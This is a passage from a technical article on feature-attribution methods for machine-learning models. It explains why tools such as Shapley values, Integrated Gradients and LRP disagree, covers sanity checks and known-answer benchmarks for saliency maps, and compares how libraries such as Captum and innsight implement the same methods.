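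These simulations also leave out the hard cases. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their data had no correlated features and no interactions (effects that depend on two or more features together). With the product $x_1 x_2$, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ changes the contribution of $x_1$ by $(x_1 - x_2 - 1)/2$. This change varies from one input to the next, so the methods no longer differ only by a constant.

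### When a disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey generalize this idea. They say that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. The path is the route from the baseline to the input, a straight line in Integrated Gradients. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method tries and how often.

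In the Shapley formula, the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Analysts commonly define it in one of two ways. The *interventional* version fills in absent features from the comparison data, regardless of the present features' values. The *conditional* version averages only over cases that match those values. The two versions agree when the features are independent, but can differ greatly when they aren't.

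For example, suppose the bank's model outputs an applicant's income and ignores her spending. In the bank's data the two are always equal and average 0, and this applicant has 1 on both. The interventional version gives income a Shapley value of 1 and spending a value of 0, because setting spending alone leaves the expected output at 0. The conditional version gives each feature 1/2, because knowing that either one is 1 raises the expected output to 1. The interventional values describe what the model uses, while the conditional values describe what the features reveal about the output. An analyst who confused them could accuse the bank of using a feature that the model ignores.

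Sarpong and Commey suggest four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps turn up no difference.

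For tools A and B, the analyst already has a clue, since their contributions add up to different totals. She should find out why before she worries about the applicant's job. (The same taxonomy includes a reporting checklist that would have spared her the detective work.)

Few disagreements can meet the condition that both methods share every choice. The gradient has no baseline, so a comparison between it and the Shapley value fails immediately. Sarpong and Commey accept this, and say that it would be strange if such methods agreed. But methods that do share every choice will often return the same numbers by definition, in which case only bugs and sampling error can make their results differ. The protocol is therefore more useful for dismissing disagreements than for finding ones that matter.

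The condition also seems too strict. When a model is additive, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree at any shared baseline. They disagreed about $\min(x_1, x_2)$ in the earlier example because that function isn't additive. The two methods use different paths, so by Sarpong and Commey's condition their disagreement reflects only the choice of method. Yet an analyst who saw it could infer something about the model, namely that it combines the two features in some way.

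### Searching for regions where explanations agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) use disagreement this way in *GRANITE*. They trace it to how a method masks features (simulates their absence) and how it counts interactions. The masking options are a single baseline and the interventional and conditional versions above. For interactions, a method can measure a feature's effect when every other feature is absent (the *pure* effect), its effect when every other feature is present (the *full* effect), or something in between, such as the Shapley value.

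The product $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(1, 1)$ shows all three. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output by 1, its pure effect. Adding it last raises the output by 3, its full effect, and the Shapley value is the average, 2. The difference between the full and pure effects, also 2, is the interaction, which is the part of the change that needs both features to move. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two explanations use the same masking, the difference between them is always a weighted sum of the model's interactions. When two explanations of a single prediction treat interactions the same way, but one uses interventional masking and the other uses conditional masking, any difference between them comes from dependence between the features.

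So removing interactions and dependence should remove the disagreement. GRANITE looks for regions of the data where both are weak. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with the model

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4,$$

where $X_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $X_4$ tends to follow $X_3$. Across all the data the pure effect of $X_1$ is 0, because its positive and negative effects cancel out, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among records with $X_2 = 1$ both effects are $3x_1$, and among the rest both are $-3x_1$. Similarly, conditional masking gives $X_4$ extra credit for what it reveals about $X_3$, and splitting the data by $X_3$ removes that.

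The program finds its regions much as a decision tree does, by trying many splits and keeping those that reduce disagreement the most. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, with three kinds of model. The table gives the disagreement remaining on held-out data, as a percentage of the disagreement without splits. The ranges cover the three kinds of model.

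| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Full and pure effects on model performance | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional and interventional effects on single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and interventional effects on model performance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

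The reductions are large, but the program chose its regions to reduce this same disagreement. The regions themselves are more persuasive. In one analysis, the program split the data by working day and hour. The model predicted the most rentals at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A single account of how the hour affects rentals blends these two patterns, which the program found by trying to reduce the disagreement.

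Schwarzschild and colleagues got their tools to agree by changing the model, whereas GRANITE keeps the model and changes the comparison group. It measures a feature's contribution relative to other records in the same region, so the analyst now compares an hour with other hours on working days instead of with all hours. This often answers a better question, but it is a different question from the original. The approach also suits effects that change abruptly. For the product $x_1 x_2$ of two continuous features, some interaction remains in any region of nonzero size, and Herbinger and colleagues say that smooth effects may need so many regions that the result is hard to interpret. Reporting pairs of features together can reduce the number of regions needed.

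### A theorem about the wrong question

Two tools can be built on all the same choices and agree perfectly, yet still not help with what the user wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem isn't about disagreement and doesn't cover every method, although Sarpong and Commey take it to show that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a kind of faithfulness, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

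It covers methods that are both complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves as one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, for example that the output rises or that it falls. She sees the attributions and nothing else. Specificity is the probability that she correctly keeps the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that she correctly switches to the second, again in the worst case. The theorem says that, whatever rule she uses,

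$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets 1/2 for both, so the attributions can't guarantee her anything better than guessing.

There are two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take values outside this neighbourhood, more than $\delta$ from its present value, and that at least part of the baseline falls there. The second is that the possible models include piecewise linear functions that can continue any local behaviour outside the neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and attributions do reveal how linear models behave.

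An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the present value 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises as $3x$ until $x = 0.5$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the present value, so any complete method gives the feature a contribution of +1 in both. But near $x = 1$, increasing the feature raises model A's output and lowers model B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

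This rules out two common uses of these methods, unless the user knows more about the model. One is *recourse*, telling a refused applicant which way to change a feature. The other is checking whether a model relies on *spurious features*, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, by seeing whether their attributions are near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' outcomes. The theorem may not strictly apply there, since it needs a feature with more than a few possible values and a criterion is either in force or not. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion that helps by itself and does equal harm alongside a second one has a Shapley value of zero.

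The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they were also near chance on images.

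Koenen and Wright had found almost the reverse, with the gradient poor and Integrated Gradients good. The results are compatible because Koenen and Wright scored methods on how much a feature had contributed, while Bilodeau and colleagues scored them on what happens if the feature changes. This reversal is the best evidence for the view that the tools answer different questions, since each kind of tool did well when the test matched what it measures. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient can always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still can't guarantee this.

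### What would count as a tool being wrong

If every disagreement can be explained by a difference in the question being answered, there may be no way to show that a tool is wrong. Sarpong and Commey come close to this view, since they trace each known failure to someone using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. A determined defender can always find a question that fits a tool's answer. For example, if a tool returned $(5, 0)$ for the product at $(2, 3)$, that would correctly give the output's rise from the baseline $(1, 1)$, provided that all the credit went to the first feature.

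Tools that answer different questions can still make errors. A tool can fail to compute the quantity it is supposed to compute. The Shapley values for the product with baseline $(1, 1)$ are $(2, 3)$, so a program meant to calculate them that returns anything else has a bug or uses too few samples. A tool's output can also be unrelated to what the model learned. Schuster and Boge cite heatmaps that look much the same for a trained network and a random one, so those heatmaps don't show what the trained network learned.

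The more common error is drawing a false conclusion from correct numbers. For example, someone might see $(2, 3)$ and infer that a small increase in $x_2$ would raise the output more than the same increase in $x_1$, which is wrong, as 6.3 and 6.2 show. This kind of error is easy to detect only if the user states the question before seeing the attributions. Otherwise she can switch to a question that the numbers happen to fit.

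When the question is about how the output responds to a change, the user can skip the attribution and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test for spurious features, which tries $n$ random values of the feature within $\delta$ of the present one and flags the feature if the output moves enough at any of them. If the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, the test never flags a feature that has no effect, and it catches one that can move the output by $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

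$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The user also has to know $L$, which may be hard to bound for a large network.

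Questions about credit are harder to settle because there may be nothing to check the answers against. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value split the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ differently, even though both use the model's true behaviour and the same baseline. Running the model more times would not show a user which split to prefer.

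## The case for testing tools where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a deployed model to check a tool against. A tester can instead build or alter a model so that she knows in advance something a correct explanation must show. People who favour these known-answer tests want them done before anyone compares tools, because tools can agree on a wrong answer.

Guided backpropagation, a method for explaining image classifiers, computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the signal passes back through a ReLU (a common unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). The resulting heatmaps, known as saliency maps, are sharp and look convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes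 in an image. An analyst who trusted agreement between tools would have taken this resemblance as evidence that the maps explain the model, even though the edge detector doesn't use the model.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the *model-randomisation test* to catch tools like this. It has four steps:

1. Explain the trained network's output for an image.
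2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and explain the output for the same image again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new explanation is to the first one.

The tester knows that the explanation should change, because the network has lost what it learned, but she never finds out which explanation is correct. For example, the gradient of the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation.

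The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The maps from both failed methods stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that nobody should use either method to debug a model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the testers randomized the weights in several blocks of the network. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the testers ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero,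 and the shape of the digit remains visible even if the gradients are noise.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks could only guess on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An analyst could have mistaken the resulting map for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

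### The dispute over what the test measures

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to how the test scores similarity. One of its measures, the structural similarity index, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

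where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. A tool that returns fresh random noise every time has zero covariance, so this factor is close to its minimum and the tool gets an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success may have come from being noisy.

They also argue that a faithful explanation shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, no layers built on top of them can respond to it either, so the explanation should give the lake no credit before or after the top layers are randomized. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. A theorem in the paper implies that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group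 of the same size, then under random weights the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of overtaking a positive contribution from the stronger one.

A conflict between tests motivated the paper. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP do badly on the test that randomizes a network's weights, but they clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding image regions that lower the network's output when blurred. Several of the paper's authors helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but anyone with the formula can check the point about noise. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to the weights, but they want the randomization test used as a pass-or-fail check and not as a ranking.

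Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task instead. When a picture contains only a digit, a random network's map and a correct map of the trained network may both highlight the digit. They therefore made images for which the two maps should differ. Each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the one from the first group. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it's enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad.

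Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried two ways to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each explanation over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise seems to explain a small part of the differences. The second drops the similarity measure and checks whether the explanation becomes more disordered once the whole network is random. No method did best across all the networks and datasets.

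### Planting faults for the tools to find

A tool's output can depend on the model's weights and still be useless for finding a particular fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and checked which ones 15 attribution methods would expose. The faults came from the training data, the model or the inputs at test time.

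| Class | Planted fault | Did the attributions expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All birds shown against sky, all dogs against bamboo | Yes, they highlighted the background |
| Data | 10% of training labels flipped | No, an image's map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong |
| Model | Weights randomised from the top layer down | Not with guided backpropagation, some versions of LRP and related methods |
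| Test time | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other images | Not by eye, though most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

The background result is less solid than it looks. The network had certainly learned to use the background, since it could tell empty sky from empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy. The testers used two masks as the correct answer. The strict one gave all the credit to the background, and most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on similarity to it. The relaxed one weighted the background by the method's own attribution for that background without an animal, and scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. The relaxed mask is a weak standard because it is made partly from the output of the method being tested. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise, scored 0.98 on the relaxed mask and 0.075 on the strict one.

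They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw images of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They firmly rejected the models that made wrong predictions, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They needed the maps most when the fault was a misleading background. In that case, most said the map did not highlight what they expected, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods, and some people still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on attributions in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves. Still, even when a tool finds a planted fault, its user may not act on it.

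### Unit tests for attribution

Programmers use unit tests to check each small piece of a program's behaviour against a known result. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) and another benchmark, Compare-xAI, apply this idea to attribution methods. For its tests on tabular data, XAI-Units sets a small network's weights by hand so that the network follows a chosen rule exactly. A network trained on data made with the rule might not follow it exactly, as the earlier example of the irrelevant variable *num2* suggested.

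One test covers interactions. A feature $c$ is 0 or 1, and it determines the weight on another feature $x$. In a credit model, for instance, income might count for more if the applicant is older. Let the weight on income be 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$, and take an older applicant with $x = 2$. The model $M$ outputs $3 \times 2 = 6$. Lee and colleagues define the correct answer by setting income to zero first and then the age group:

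$$\text{income: } M(2,1) - M(0,1) = 6 - 0 = 6, \qquad \text{age group: } M(0,1) - M(0,0) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

Gradient times input gives income $2 \times 3 = 6$, which is correct. Computing the Shapley values requires one more output, $M(2,0) = 2$. Adding income first raises the output by 2 and adding it second raises it by 6, so income gets the average, 4, and the age group gets the remaining 2. The mean squared error is $\bigl((4-6)^2 + (2-0)^2\bigr)/2 = 4$, even though the tool computed the Shapley values correctly.

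So the known answer depends on a decision about which feature gets credit for an interaction, and another test makes the opposite decision. In that test, features cancel each other, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative about a patient's risk. If one feature would have added 5 and a second cancels it, the test's correct answer is $(5, -5)$. This gives the first feature its effect when the second is absent, whereas the interaction test gave income its effect when the age group was present. The Shapley value is $(2.5, -2.5)$, and a method that uses only the gradient, which is zero, returns $(0, 0)$.

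The table gives the average error of six methods on the hand-built networks, where lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Cancellation | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
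| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

All six methods handle a weighted sum, but none is the most accurate in every case. Some of the errors depend on which answer is treated as correct, as the worked example shows. That can't explain the gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, because both estimate the same quantity. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's trouble to fitting a linear model to a nonlinear function. But KernelSHAP is exact for any function when fitted over all the subsets, so too few samples is a more likely cause if the two tools shared a baseline.

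Another test revealed a fault in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT. Some features in the test add the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so they should get no credit. Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while the other methods had none. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of to the scores from which the network computes them. Applying the step to the scores reduced the error to zero.

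### Whether small built models are a fair test

A tool that handles ten features and a hand-written rule may still fail on a deployed model with billions of weights. A failure on a simple test may not carry over either. On the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks but 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients are exactly zero.

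Their test on language models supports the objection more strongly. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give one fixed response whenever a rare word appeared in the prompt, so a good tool should give that word most of the credit for the response. One version kept its ordinary abilities, with 50.8% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems. The other was trained so heavily on the rare word that its accuracy fell to 8.0%. The best method, which removes one piece of the prompt at a time, scored 1.000 on the damaged version and only 0.078 on the version that kept its abilities.

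Lee and colleagues reply that only built models guarantee a known answer, and that their rules imitate situations that occur in practice. They also point out, correctly, that the five methods ranked in the same order on both language models. But on the working version, the scores ranged from −0.006 to 0.078 with standard deviations of 0.05 or more, so the order there doesn't mean much.

A better reply is to plant known answers in more realistic material. The tests with bird and dog backgrounds did this with photographs. *EXACT* (2024) presents a platform for benchmarks with known answers, including one that combines synthetic changes with magnetic resonance images. The known answers in such tests are somewhat less certain, because a trained network may not use the planted signal as the test's designers intended.

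Masking seems to avoid the problem, since it works on the deployed model itself and needs no known answer. The tester hides the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. A large fall counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful. Binder and colleagues used a version of this test to find that LRP beat the gradient.

However, these scores can't be compared fairly across models. Imagine two credit models that use only income, in thousands of dollars, at a bank whose applicants all earn at least 20. For incomes of 20 or more, both models output income divided by 100. Below 20, where neither had training data, the first still outputs income divided by 100, while the second outputs 0.5. For an applicant who earns 60, both output 0.6, and the correct explanation of both is income. If a tester masks income by setting it to zero, the first model's output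 falls by 0.6 and the second's by 0.1. The same correct explanation then looks six times as faithful for the first model, only because the two models differ at an income no applicant has.

Comparing several tools on one model with one kind of mask removes this unfairness, but the ranking is still unreliable because another kind of mask can produce a different one. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues that found such rankings inconsistent. Binder and colleagues concede that different ways of altering the image give different measurements, but they defend masking because it at least tests explanations of a trained model, whereas randomisation produces a model that no one would deploy.

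### Testing in 2026

Researchers are still building tests with known answers. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) compares explanation algorithms on synthetic data with relationships fixed in advance, including inverse and conditional ones, and maps which features depend on which. It uses the comparison to find the best tool for a given kind of data and tools that complement each other. The map, like the formula behind *num2*, describes the data and not necessarily the trained model.

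*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) sets out a stricter procedure for a tool that reads a model's neurons. Before using the tool on any model, researchers must run nine checks on it with that model, even if it has already passed on another. Two of the checks test whether the readings can be told apart from what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce alone. If they can't, nobody should interpret the readings. The other seven measure how much the readings depend on factors such as the number and length of the prompts, and researchers must report the results as limits on the tool's use.

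## How far the same method differs between software libraries

Running one method in several libraries with the same settings mostly tests the software, because the numbers should match.

### Five packages against a sixth

Koenen and Wright (2023) ran this test in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* to validate innsight, a package they wrote for the statistical language R. They compared its scores with those of five Python packages: Captum, SHAP, Zennit, iNNvestigate and DeepLIFT (which accompanies the method of the same name). Zennit and iNNvestigate concentrate on gradients and LRP.

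They built 32 small architectures. Eight were dense networks with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and one or five outputs. The other 24 took 32-by-32-pixel colour images and had one convolutional layer. Some of these also had a pooling layer, which shrinks the image by keeping the maximum or the average of each small patch. Half of the 32 architectures used ReLU units and half used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Half had biases, which are constants added to each unit's input.

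Koenen and Wright created 1,600 untrained networks by giving each architecture 50 sets of random weights. They explained 16 random inputs per network and recorded the mean absolute difference between innsight's scores and the other package's. They treated differences of up to $10^{-6}$ as rounding error, because the programs store numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits.

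| Method | Settings given to every package | Differences above the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | none needed | none |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 steps, zero or random baseline | the DeepLIFT package |
| DeepLIFT | zero or random reference | a few tanh networks, by up to $10^{-3}$ |
| DeepSHAP | 32 baselines | SHAP, mainly with max pooling |
| LRP, simple and ε rules | ε = 0.01 | iNNvestigate, almost only in tanh networks |
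| LRP, α-β rule | α = 1 or α = 2 | iNNvestigate, only in networks with biases |

Most of the scores matched. Each package was compared only with innsight, but any two packages that are each within $10^{-6}$ of innsight are within $2 \times 10^{-6}$ of each other. So if tools A and B in the loan example were the same method from two of these packages, with the same settings, the analyst should expect almost identical scores for the applicant's job. Scores of +0.05 and −0.2 would be a reason to look for a bug or an overlooked setting.

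### Why some scores differed

The packages compute Integrated Gradients using gradients at different points along the line from the baseline to the input. The DeepLIFT package evaluates the gradient at the middle of each step (a midpoint Riemann sum), while innsight and Zennit evaluate it at the end of each step (a right Riemann sum).

For example, take $f(x) = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the correct contribution is 1. The gradient is $2x$. With 10 steps, the right sum gives

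$$\frac{1}{10}\left(2 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.2 + \dots + 2 \times 1.0\right) = 1.1,$$

and the middle sum gives

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(2 \times 0.05 + 2 \times 0.15 + \dots + 2 \times 0.95\right) = 1.0.$$

The right sum is too high because the gradient increases along the path and the sum uses the gradient at the end of each step. Its error here is $1/n$ for $n$ steps, which is 0.05 at 20 steps and 0.02 at 50.

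An error of this size can change a ranking. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 1.05x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the right sum with 10 steps gives $(1.1, 1.05)$ and ranks $x_1$ first. The middle sum gives $(1.0, 1.05)$ and ranks $x_2$ first, which is correct. Checking completeness would reveal the problem, because the right sum's attributions add up to 2.15 but the output rises by only 2.05.

Koenen and Wright list Captum, Zennit and innsight as using the right Riemann sum in their comparison. On $x^2$ with 20 steps, those three packages would all return 1.05 and only the DeepLIFT package would return the correct answer, 1, so a majority vote would reject it. The DeepLIFT package isn't always more accurate, though. For $f(x) = \max(0, x - 0.33)$, whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1, its sum and the right Riemann sum both give 0.7 with 10 steps, and the correct contribution is 0.67.

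For DeepSHAP, the SHAP package differed from innsight and Captum. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input, which only works for a function of one number. A max-pooling layer takes several numbers, so each package's developers needed another rule. Suppose a patch has two cells, with values 3 and 1 for the input and 0 and 2 for the baseline. The layer's output rises from 2 for the baseline to 3 for the input, but the maximum moves from the second cell to the first. The code has to divide the credit for the rise between the two cells. According to Koenen and Wright, innsight and Captum use the two separate maxima, 3 and 2, while SHAP uses the larger of the two.

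The third difference involves biases. LRP's α-β rule handles the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately and gives them weights α and β, which add up to 1. Koenen and Wright isolated the problem with a network that has one input $x = 1$, one weight $w = 1$ and a bias $b = -0.25$, so the output is 0.75. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive part counts. The bias is negative, so it adds nothing to the denominator, and the input's score is

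$$\frac{xw}{xw + \max(b, 0)} \times 0.75 = \frac{1}{1 + 0} \times 0.75 = 0.75.$$

iNNvestigate returned 1. Koenen and Wright suspect that it counts the bias in the positive part despite its sign, and the arithmetic supports them, since $\frac{1}{1 - 0.25} \times 0.75 = 1$. With α = 2, the two packages returned 1.5 and 2.

With one feature, this only changes the size of the score, but with more features it could change the ranking. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two ReLU units, one computing $x_1 - 0.5$ and the other $0.8x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ the units output 0.5 and 0.8, and with α = 1 the published formula gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ those same scores. If Koenen and Wright are right about the cause, iNNvestigate would give $x_1$ a score of $\frac{1}{1 - 0.5} \times 0.5 = 1$ and rank it above $x_2$.

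The remaining differences came mostly from saturated tanh units, those on the flat ends of the curve. There, large changes in input produce tiny changes in output, which can be smaller than the rounding error. For example, tanh(9) and tanh(10) differ by about $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$, but adjacent single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. When the Rescale rule divides such a difference by a small change in input, it magnifies the error. Packages also handle near-zero input changes differently. DeepSHAP repeats the DeepLIFT calculation for every baseline, so these errors accumulate.

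### What the comparison couldn't test

Random weights are enough to find many bugs, because a correct program should match the formula for any weights. But the networks were shallow, and rounding errors can grow with depth. Koenen and Wright warn that under LRP's simple and ε rules, large positive and negative terms can cancel in the denominator and inflate the scores passed to the layer below. In a very deep network, these scores can approach the limits of what the computer can represent. Training may also push more tanh units onto the flat ends of the curve. So the agreement to six decimals might not hold in a trained network with 50 layers.

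The networks also lacked many common components, such as batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages from the training data. When batch normalisation sits between a convolutional layer and its activation function, innsight applies the Rescale rule even if the user chose DeepLIFT's alternative RevealCancel rule. Koenen and Wright disclose this but couldn't measure its effect with these networks. They also couldn't have caught the fault that Lee and colleagues found in Captum's DeepLIFT, because it was in a step that turns scores into probabilities, and the architectures Koenen and Wright describe end before that step.

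The comparison omitted SmoothGrad and expected gradients because both use random samples, so their results would match only with the same seed and the same order of calculations. Koenen and Wright argue that both methods are probably right too, since they are built on gradients that did match. This argument is reasonable for the core calculation, but it doesn't cover how each package draws its samples.

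The comparison is least informative about users who keep the default settings, because Koenen and Wright gave every package the same number of steps, the same baseline and the same ε. They also had to change how innsight handles average-pooling layers for LRP, because Captum and iNNvestigate support only the simple rule there. The results therefore show that these packages can agree when someone knowledgeable configures them to match, which a user who runs two packages with their default settings has not done.

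### Defaults and later versions

Captum, a widely used package, defaults to 50 steps of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation. This method spaces its points unevenly and weights them so that smooth functions need few points. For $x^2$, it gives 1, apart from rounding error. Captum also offers the right and middle sums as options, so changing this setting can still produce the difference that Koenen and Wright found.

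The default baseline matters more. If the user doesn't supply one, Captum uses zero for every feature. For an image, that often means a black picture. For the loan applicant, it means a person aged zero with no income, debt or job, unless the bank has rescaled its data. If the bank has centred each feature on its average, Captum compares her with the average applicant instead. Two analysts who both leave the setting blank could therefore get different explanations from the same version of Captum if their banks prepare the data differently.

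Another switch changes what Captum calculates. By default, Captum multiplies the average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, as in the Integrated Gradients formula. With the switch off, it returns only the average gradient, which for income is in score per dollar, and the results no longer add up to the change in output. Captum can also report the gap between the scores' total and the change in output, which would have revealed the 1.1 above, but only if the user asks for it.

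Packages can use the name "Shapley values" for different quantities. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, reports that almost all the other packages it reviews calculate only marginal Shapley values, which this reference calls interventional. The shapr package calculates conditional ones. In the earlier example, where income and spending were always equal and the model used only income, an analyst who switched from SHAP to shapr could see the scores change from $(1, 0)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$ without a bug in either package.

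Conversely, packages with different names can share code. According to *shapr*, the R package shapper is just a wrapper for the KernelSHAP implementation in the Python library SHAP, so an analyst who uses shapper to check a KernelSHAP result from that library is running the same code twice. Similarly, *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) says that inseq, a package for explaining models that generate text, ported its methods from Captum.

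For LIME and Grad-CAM, package-by-package comparisons like the innsight one are hard to find. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, says that no best-practice standard exists for research or evaluation. Many papers that propose a new variant compare it only with standard LIME. Those that include another variant often use S-LIME or BayLIME because their code is available. These papers compare variants of the method, so they don't show whether two packages' implementations of standard LIME would return the same scores.

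Koenen and Wright tested releases that are now old: Captum 0.6.0, SHAP 0.44.0, Zennit 0.5.0, iNNvestigate 2.0.2 and DeepLIFT 0.6.13. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* lists version 0.8.0, which includes changes to feature attribution. Developers may therefore have since removed the differences in how the libraries handle max pooling and biases. Koenen and Wright published their code, and an analyst would need to rerun the comparison on the versions she uses before treating SHAP's handling of max pooling, for instance, as a known difference today.

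### Rewriting a language model or wrapping it

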